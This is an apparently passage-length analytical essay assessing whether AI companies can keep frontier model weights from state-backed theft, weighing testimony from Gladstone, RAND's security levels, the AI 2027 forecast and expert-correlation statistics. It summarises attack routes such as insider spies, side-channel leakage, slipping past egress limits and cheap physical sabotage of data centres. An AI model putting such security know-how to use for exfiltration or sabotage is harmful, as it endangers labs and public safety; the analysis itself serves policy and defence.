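Their most specific testimony about weights came from a former OpenAI researcher. He described one flaw that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights from the servers without detection. He said that the security teams and management knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months, and that he did not know whether anyone had fixed them since. In Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded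 that it was unclear what the claims referred to but that they "appear outdated", which does not deny that the flaws once existed.

Harris and Harris reasoned that if they had heard about the flaws, China probably had too. That does not follow, because a worried researcher might confide in security consultants without ever speaking to a spy. If accurate, the researcher's account is good evidence that OpenAI's defences once had serious flaws, but not that anyone exploited them.

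The brothers also told Perrigo that attackers had stolen intellectual property in an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre. They had learned of the attack from national security officials and data centre operators. "Intellectual property" could mean weights, but it could equally mean code or designs.

One former OpenAI researcher objected only to the report's account of motives. The Harrises thought that most lab executives underestimated foreign spies. The researcher guessed that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger but did not care, because the government would do little to punish bad security, whereas they would lose their power if they fell behind in the race. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. He agreed that China had probably penetrated the company.

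### What Gladstone's sources thought possible

Some of the labs' strongest critics still thought strong defences were possible. A security expert who often works with the labs told Harris and Harris that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". Work begun when their report came out in April 2025 would have finished between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. The expert thought SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new data centres.

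A former operative of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, called SL5 "really hard" and said that even people who understand cybersecurity underestimate it. Another cyber operative said that the government could do it, but that it would be a "mega-project". These estimates are more useful than the general statements about penetration, because people who have attacked well-defended targets know what stopped them. The two operatives' views put Gladstone's sources near the middle of the range of opinion that RAND found, and make them much less pessimistic than the experts who thought nothing would ever work.

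The Harrises are more pessimistic about the signals that computers give off. Others had argued that these signals carry too little data to leak a whole model, though they might reveal the key that decrypts one. A spy would need to collect about 32 kilobytes every second for a year to steal a terabyte. A typical 32-byte encryption key would leak in about half a minute at one byte a second.

Harris and Harris nevertheless thought it plausible that some states could steal weights directly in this way. They redacted most of their reasons but gave one example, a live demonstration in which hackers worked out a small model's architecture from the power its hardware consumed. An architecture contains far less data than the weights, so the demonstration doesn't show that a spy could collect a whole model. The redacted evidence may be stronger.

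The Harris brothers want the NSA to work directly with every frontier lab and intelligence agencies to help design data centres and AI chips from the start. They also recommend making more of the components in the United States and vetting staff better. Much of this would make sense even if no lab had a spy today, because chips and buildings take years to design and companies would need them before a serious attack. But they also wrote that the United States had no lead to lose until it had secured its labs. That claim depends on China already having the labs' work or being able to take it at will.

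The secure building the Harrises propose would not help much if spies are as common as they fear and the same people work in it. They accept that strict vetting could exclude some of the most capable researchers, and they want the government to weigh each security measure against how much it slows the work. Gladstone's business is advising the government on this kind of problem, so it gains from official concern about it.

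Other writers have since used the report as evidence. An August 2025 article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, used Andreessen's "swiss cheese" phrase to describe the labs "as things stand now" and then cited Gladstone. The phrase was 17 months old by then, and Andreessen, an investor, had used it to make a point about open research. Gladstone's interviews are separate evidence, but the Harrises had also read RAND's study and the Leopold Aschenbrenner essay that includes the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, so the same warning in all these places does not amount to four independent confirmations.

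### A forecast of theft in early 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this detailed scenario, AI systems take over AI research, the United States and China race each other, and China steals the best American model in early 2027. Dean (2025), one of the co-authors, explained the numbers behind the theft in *Security Forecast*.

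Dean adapted the five security levels of Nevo and colleagues into levels for weights, WSL1 to WSL5. A company reaches a level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class from stealing the weights in under two months. The table gives his forecast for the leading American company. The last column gives the calculated time to copy the whole file if egress controls limited the flow to 100 kilobytes per second.

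| Date | Forecast level | Size of the best model | Time to copy at 100 KB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | WSL2 | 4 terabytes | About 15 months |
| December 2026 | WSL3 | 8 terabytes | About 2.5 years |
| April 2027 | WSL3 | 10 terabytes | About 3.2 years |
| August 2027 | WSL4 | 8 terabytes | About 2.5 years |
| December 2027 | WSL5 | 5 terabytes | About 19 months |

Stealing a ten-terabyte model in two months would require moving about 1.9 megabytes per second, 19 times the rate in the last column. The scenario therefore assumes that the company has not imposed a limit that strict, or that the attackers have defeated it. Dean wrote that restricting fast connections out of data centres was the main challenge in reaching WSL3, and he expected companies to take it on in 2026.

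Dean's top level is weaker than it sounds, because an OC5 operation can last for years. If a company has a 95 percent chance of preventing theft in each two-month period and the periods are independent, its chance of preventing theft for two years is 0.95^12, or about 54 percent. The forum participant who defined "state-proof" as an 80 to 90 percent chance over two years set a considerably higher standard.

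He put the leading start-ups at WSL2 in late 2024, mainly because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at such a company worked with the weights every day. He also assumed that about five of them, or 0.5 percent, were passing secrets to China, a rate based roughly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. He had no evidence about spies at any AI company.

For several other estimates, Dean relied on polls of people at AI security workshops. In the first, from November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen thought no company would achieve SL5 without legal pressure and government help. Only six thought the government could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 within six months if it made this its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion.

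These are opinions about the future from people who chose to attend an AI security workshop in Berkeley, so they were probably more worried than other specialists. They also did not predict that strong defences would fail.

In a second poll, in January 2025, ten workshop participants estimated a 51 percent chance that a group of 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project had tried to avoid this. That is about a one in 280 chance for each researcher, if the cases are independent. Sella Nevo's illustration, in which a company is 98 percent sure of each employee, implies a higher risk of one in 50.

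The same ten people gave a 41.5 percent chance that a computing cluster as large as Stargate, OpenAI's planned network of data centres, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this figure because the scenario assumes faster AI progress and more government involvement, and he predicted WSL5 for the end of 2027. That date therefore depends on the scenario's assumptions, and he was more optimistic than the people he had polled.

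In the scenario, the theft also brings China nearly level with the United States and leads the American government to help the company defend itself. Dean thought a top-priority effort would then need about 12 months to get from WSL3 to WSL5. If China never steals the model, the United States keeps its lead of about six months, but the government loses one of its main reasons for acting quickly. The government also has no reason to act if China steals the model and Washington does not notice. The ten participants put the chance that Washington would discover a 2027 theft within a month at slightly less than even.

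Nobody can check the forecast of a theft until 2027, but events have tested some of the reasoning behind it. Dean expected American companies to have little incentive to improve their security during 2025. Anthropic's work on egress controls and OpenAI's reported move to isolated machines that year suggest he underestimated how much effort they would make. His estimate of the security level they would reach looks more accurate. In a more finely graded version of the forecast, he put the leading company at 2.7 at the end of 2025, which fits Lisa Thiergart's view in May 2025 that most companies were moving from SL2 to SL3.

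### Writers who want the government to help

The opinion column that The Cipher Brief published in spring 2025 starts from the premise that AI companies cannot protect their unreleased models on their own. Its evidence all comes from public reports. The security company CrowdStrike had found that China-related hacking rose by 150 percent in 2024, and Chinese hackers had recently broken into Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone networks. These are good reasons to expect attempts, but they don't show how well an isolated model would withstand them.

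The column adds that Chinese developers could use a stolen large model to train smaller, cheaper ones through distillation, as DeepSeek had done with its own R1. They would then need fewer of the advanced chips that the United States refuses to sell them. This partly answers the objection that a state short of chips could make little use of stolen weights, though such a state would still need some computing power to run the large model while training the small ones.

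The column proposes modest remedies. American intelligence agencies would warn companies about operations against them, and security agencies would publish voluntary guidance on protecting unreleased models. The president would put one agency in charge of helping the sector, and companies would set up a centre for sharing information about attacks. These measures would help even if companies are better defended than the column assumes. But if the column is right about how weak their defences are, the measures could not fully fix them, because advice and warnings would not give a company the secure chips and isolated buildings that SL5 requires.

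The value of closing it depends partly on how far ahead the American companies are. The column cites estimates that Chinese models were seven to ten months behind. In testimony to the House science committee, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put DeepSeek's most impressive advances about eight months behind the best American models. He thought calling DeepSeek a Sputnik moment was misleading, because it had matched earlier American models and relied heavily on American technology.

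If China can catch up by itself, a theft would gain it at most about eight months, by Fist's estimate. Zhipu's quick progress in hacking also suggests that the gain would be limited. Dean would reply that the lead is worth more once models speed up AI research, because a small advantage can then grow. People who expect that soon have a stronger reason to pay for SL5 than people who expect steady progress.

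Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told Perrigo that there was a "bad offense / defense mismatch" between Chinese attackers and American AI firms. He reasoned that criminal gangs had already accessed Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. This reasoning is sound for companies with defences like Nvidia's at the time, but it doesn't show what a company with SL4 defences could withstand.

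Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified about distillation to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026. Mahmood (2026) quoted the committee's own 2025 finding that DeepSeek had very probably distilled OpenAI's models illegally, and said that independent reporting had corroborated it. If Congress cites this testimony in a later report, it would partly be citing its own earlier conclusion. Mahmood added that V3, the model underlying R1, often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This suggests distillation, but a model could also pick up the habit from ChatGPT answers posted online.

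### A strategy that relies on sabotage

Most of these writers treat weak defences as a problem to fix, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes weak defences part of a plan for keeping the peace. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies.

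Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state racing towards highly capable AI endangers every other state, whether or not it keeps control of the system. Its rivals can therefore threaten to sabotage the project through covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on its data centres. If every leading state expects this, none has much to gain from a reckless race. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea that neither side could survive a nuclear war.

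The plan requires that a state can damage a rival's project, not that it can steal the weights. A limit on outgoing data could therefore make theft very slow while barely weakening deterrence. The broader protections in SL5, such as isolated networks and a secure supply chain, would also make covert sabotage harder. If both sides adopted them, each would have to rely more on physical attacks, which are much more dangerous to threaten. Each side also has to know when its rival is getting close, so complete secrecy would weaken deterrence too.

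Gladstone's sources offered better evidence about sabotage than about theft. A special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attacker could destroy a key part of a $2 billion data centre for less than $20,000. The data centre's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. But one of the operators also said simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack, so a threat based on them might not last long.

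## How far each group's access and interests should count

A person can judge whether an AI company could stop an OC5 operation only if they know both how the company guards its weights and how the strongest states break in. Hardly anyone who has spoken publicly knows both, and many speakers benefit if people believe a particular answer.

| Group | What its members can see | What they usually cannot see | What they gain from "this cannot be stopped" | What they gain from "this can be stopped" |
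|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives and security staff | Their own defences and the attacks they detect | State methods that nobody has detected; rivals' defences | Release from promises they cannot keep; a case for government help | Trust from customers, investors and government buyers |
| Former company staff turned critics | The defences as they stood when they left | Later repairs; state methods | Attention to their warnings | Support for the charge that the company was careless |
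| Intelligence and cyber officials | State attack methods, including their own side's; secret cases | How a company trains and serves its models | Bigger budgets and powers; an excuse for past thefts | Credit for the help their agencies give |
| Independent security specialists | Public research; systems that clients and contacts show them | Most secret methods; most companies' full systems | Alarm about the threat, but no demand for a hopeless task | Funding and customers for the defences they design |
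| Think-tank authors, forecasters and investors | Published work and what their sources tell them | Company defences and state methods | Support for open models or for deterrence | Support for secure data centres and closed models |

Which source is most reliable depends on the question. Jason Clinton knows better than any official how many Anthropic employees could copy Claude's weights today, but a former NSA leader knows more about how a foreign service would recruit one of them. Specialists who design defences have thought hardest about what a company could build in five years, and staff who have worked to a launch date can judge whether managers would accept the delay those defences would cause. Investors and most think-tank authors have no special access to any of this, so the strength of their claims depends on the evidence they cite.

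### Interests that pull both ways

Anthropic's pessimism about stopping a top-tier state could hurt the company as well as help it, so it shouldn't be dismissed as merely convenient. A company that calls it impossible to keep its model weights from such a state may free itself from a commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026. But its customers, including the US government, which uses Claude for classified work, may reasonably wonder whether it can protect their files either. Lawmakers may also conclude that the company needs rules.

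A company also takes a risk when it claims it can stop a top-tier state, because a single theft would prove it wrong. This may be one reason why OpenAI promises effort and doesn't name a class of attacker.

A group's interests can also change without any change in how hard models are to steal. Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 claim that models were easy to steal helped Meta while it was giving its models away, but would have embarrassed the company after it stopped.

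Anthropic's share-sale filing warned that nation-states might gain access to its proprietary data, but the warning is weak evidence of what its engineers believe. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger disclosed before they bought. The warning does show that Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk worth mentioning.

The moderate position, that companies are not ready but could be, also suits some of the people who hold it, so being in the middle of the range doesn't make it neutral. Dan Lahav's company, Irregular, tests models for AI developers, and Lisa Thiergart leads a task force that exists to make SL5 achievable. Both would have less to do if the problem were already solved or could never be solved. This doesn't make them wrong, and people who believe a problem is serious and solvable are naturally the ones who choose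 to work on it.

### Four statements against interest

US courts generally refuse to hear evidence of what someone said outside the courtroom, but they make an exception for some statements that hurt the speaker. Under Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the speaker must be unable to testify, and the statement must have been so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reasoned that even people "who are not especially honest" tend not to incriminate themselves unless they think they are telling the truth. The court applied the exception only to the particular remarks that hurt the speaker, not to the rest of the account.

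The rule helps to show whether a speaker is sincere. A sincere speaker may still know too little to be right, so a statement also has to come from someone with relevant access.

Among company staff, Holden Karnofsky made statements that did not all help the policies he was promoting. He admitted in 2026 that Anthropic could not soon withstand state-backed attackers without something close to a pause, and he also reported pressure on its risk assessments. Both statements supported the policy change he had led. His 2023 remark that stopping a state would be "very, very hard" is better evidence of sincerity, because he was then promoting policies that would require strong security, and the difficulty made it harder to win support for them. Following the court's approach, a reader can accept that he believes the task is difficult without accepting his view that a pause by one company would do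 no good.

Anne Neuberger's admission that the United States could not adequately defend its telephone networks against Salt Typhoon deserves more weight, because former officials do not usually volunteer that the country was poorly protected in a field they were responsible for. She could still put some of the blame on the telephone companies, so the admission was not entirely against her own interest. She had excellent access to the facts about telephone networks, but not about model weights.

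The strongest example from the security specialists is the SL5 draft's concession that nobody knows how to screen training data well enough against a sophisticated attacker. Thiergart and her co-authors think SL5 can be built and want companies to adopt it. Admitting an unsolved problem can help attract research money, but it also gives companies an excuse not to begin. Because they also know the subject well, their concession is good evidence that SL5 is unfinished in at least one important respect.

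Marc Andreessen's claim that China was downloading the labs' work every night served both his argument for open models and his firm's investments. It may still be true, but it needs support from someone else.

### What lab staff may not know about states

An anonymous commenter in an online discussion of Anthropic's new policy wrote that people in AI security had criticized Clinton. They reportedly said he lacked information that would have made him more pessimistic, because he had never worked on cybersecurity for an intelligence agency. By itself, this is weak evidence about Clinton, because it is second-hand and the commenter gave no examples and already doubted that SL5 was a realistic goal.

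Clinton had spent 11 years at Google, which state hackers have attacked, so he was already familiar with the problem. Defenders at such a company learn a great deal from the attacks they catch, but they may know little about the most capable intruders, who try not to be caught. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent groups operate for years before anyone discovers them.

RAND's interviews suggest that this gap is common. The researchers found that even some senior security experts did not know about certain offensive tools, or assumed they could not work, especially those used by well-resourced states. The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary digital break-ins, but much less about physical access, supply chains, human spies and isolated networks. Reading data from the signals that equipment gives off and using a large stock of undisclosed software flaws were among the methods they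 disagreed about most. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 attackers than about OC4 and OC5.

The experts thus agreed most where many of them had direct experience, and least about top-tier states, the attackers at the centre of this dispute. One would expect this if only a few of them had seen such states' operations. The pattern doesn't show which side was right, because someone who has seen a secret method succeed may still overestimate how often it works.

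This gap matters inside companies as well as in public debate. Oliver Habryka says that when he doubted Anthropic could stop states, many of its employees told him to defer to Clinton. RAND had warned in 2024 that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its company. It accepted that such teams have good reasons to keep much of their planning secret, but this secrecy also leaves few outsiders able to correct them.

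### What officials may not know about labs

Officials may understand how a foreign intelligence service would attack, but they need a company's cooperation to learn how many systems hold its weights, which staff can access them and how much data can leave those systems.

In their 2026 letters, members of Congress had to ask for basic facts such as how many people could reach the weights, which shows how little some officials had been told. Members of Congress know less than the NSA, and the agencies may have received private briefings. But an agency can't assess a defence that a company hasn't described to it, or investigate an intrusion that nobody has reported. OpenAI, for example, did not tell the FBI about its 2023 break-in at the time.

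Someone who had worked at both a modern AI lab and a top-tier intelligence service could close much of this gap. Paul Nakasone comes closest, since he ran the NSA before he joined OpenAI's board, but he has not publicly said whether the company could withstand the kind of operation he once commanded. Chris Inglis and Rob Joyce held senior posts at the NSA and advised projects on AI security, which is less direct experience than working inside a lab. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung moved from AI companies to government institutes, but they are known for work on AI safety and policy, not for running cyber operations. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security when the team was tiny. None of these people has given a detailed public answer that draws on knowledge of both kinds of organization.

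RAND's workshops partly made up for the limits of each expert's knowledge by bringing experts together in person to question one another's estimates. An intelligence specialist could tell a company engineer that an attack thought to be impossible had happened, and the engineer could explain why it would not work against a particular system. This is a good reason to give RAND's combined judgement more weight than any one participant's.

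### How many independent voices there are

Twenty experts who agree are less convincing if they all relied on the same report. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources whose errors are related is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, the number of independent experts they are worth is:

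n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Broomell and Budescu (2009) give the formula in this form in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* and credit it to Clemen and Winkler. If r, the correlation between experts' errors, is 0, knowing one expert's error doesn't help you predict another's, so 20 experts count as 20. If r is 1, they all make exactly the same errors, so they count as one. If r is 0.5, they count as 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9.

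Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps. If r is 0.5, 100 experts count as only 1.98 independent experts, and no number of them can count as more than two. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) calls the result surprising and says an extra correlated expert usually contributes "very little".

Nobody has measured r for the people who talk about model weights, so 0.5 is an assumption. Measurements in other fields show that it is plausible but not inevitable. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, checked whether experts who had estimated quantities with known answers tended to err in the same direction. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight experts in a nuclear safety study and 0.32 among five investment managers forecasting office rents in Dutch cities. Kallen and Cooke could rule out independence in only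 about half of the 28 panels they studied.

| Average correlation of errors | What 20 experts are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 independent experts |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.32, as among the investment managers | 2.8 |
| 0.5, the assumed value | 1.9 |
| 0.55, as in the nuclear safety study | 1.7 |

The formula applies to shared errors, which agreement alone does not prove, because experts may agree simply because they are all right. But when their errors are correlated, their agreement is less reassuring. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right about 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent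 of the time. These figures come from models answering test questions and don't carry over to security experts, but people who share sources can be unanimously wrong for the same reason.

Experts' views on whether labs can protect model weights are likely to be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu explain that experts' views become similar when they use the same information, have similar training and discuss the subject with one another. In their model, the degree of overlap between pieces of evidence has the strongest influence. If every piece points the same way, experts who weigh them differently will still reach similar answers.

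RAND's study is the most important shared source. Sella Nevo and Lahav helped to write it, and Clinton, Inglis, Neuberger and Lisa Einstein advised on it. Karnofsky, who cited the study in 2026 to show how hard it is to stop a state, had also helped with it, and RAND thanked him for contributing to its editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. Anthropic quoted the same finding, Google DeepMind and the AI 2027 forecast used the study's security levels, and the Harris brothers had read it before they published their own. The anonymous commenter who criticised Clinton thought that most efforts outside the labs at state-resistant security could be traced to RAND's study and to ideas in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay.

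The speakers also repeatedly cite the same few incidents: the break-ins at Microsoft, Salt Typhoon and the theft of documents from Google. If these cases are misleading about how secure an isolated set of weights would be, they probably mislead everyone who relies on them in the same direction.

Someone who repeats RAND's conclusion may still add evidence for it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman warned non-experts against settling expert disagreements by counting how many experts are on each side, partly because a follower's opinion adds nothing to the leader's. Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, agreed that counting is often a bad idea but argued that this claim about followers is not always true. Inglis could have recognised a serious mistake in RAND's account of what states can do, so his broad agreement that AI companies are poorly defended adds some evidence, even though he advised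 on the study. A columnist who quotes RAND without being able to check its work adds publicity but no new evidence.

### People who have not spoken

By this formula, the most helpful new testimony would come from experts whose information is separate from the group's. If r is 0.5, a 21st expert from the same circle would raise the group's value from 1.905 to 1.909 independent experts. An equally accurate expert with entirely separate information would raise it to about 2.9, a gain more than 200 times as large.

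Serving intelligence officers are the most obvious group missing from the public discussion, because they cannot describe secret operations. RAND therefore had to infer the scale of state hacking from limited evidence, including published military budgets, a 2013 newspaper report that US spy agencies had carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a remark by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Such figures indicate how much states invest, but not how often their operations fail against a prepared target.

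Confidentiality agreements normally forbid company employees to describe their employer's systems, and a responsible engineer would not publish an unrepaired flaw in any case. Named sources therefore make vague statements, while specific allegations come from anonymous sources, such as the former OpenAI researcher who told the Harrises that any employee could once have copied weights without detection. Employees who think their company's security is good have little reason to contact an investigator, so anonymous interviews probably overrepresent worried employees. But the people who know of the worst failures may also have the most to lose by talking, which would bias the interviews in the opposite direction. Outsiders cannot tell which bias is larger.

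Chinese specialists are almost entirely absent from the debate. Chinese government spokespeople have denied copying American models, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has written about how dangerous those models are. Neither has discussed how hard it would be to steal one. A Chinese engineer who knew would probably take a serious legal risk by saying so.

Chinese specialists might be able to answer a safer question, which is whether their own labs can keep model weights from a top-tier state. A Chinese developer with a valuable unreleased model has to worry about the NSA, though nearly everyone in this debate pictures an American company and a Chinese thief. Its engineers have presumably asked whether they could prevent such a theft and how much doing so would slow their work. They have their own biases, but they do not need to defend Anthropic's policy, win a contract in Washington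 or persuade Congress to fund a secure data centre. If they had independently reached the same conclusion as RAND, that would support it much more strongly than agreement from another American expert who had read the study.
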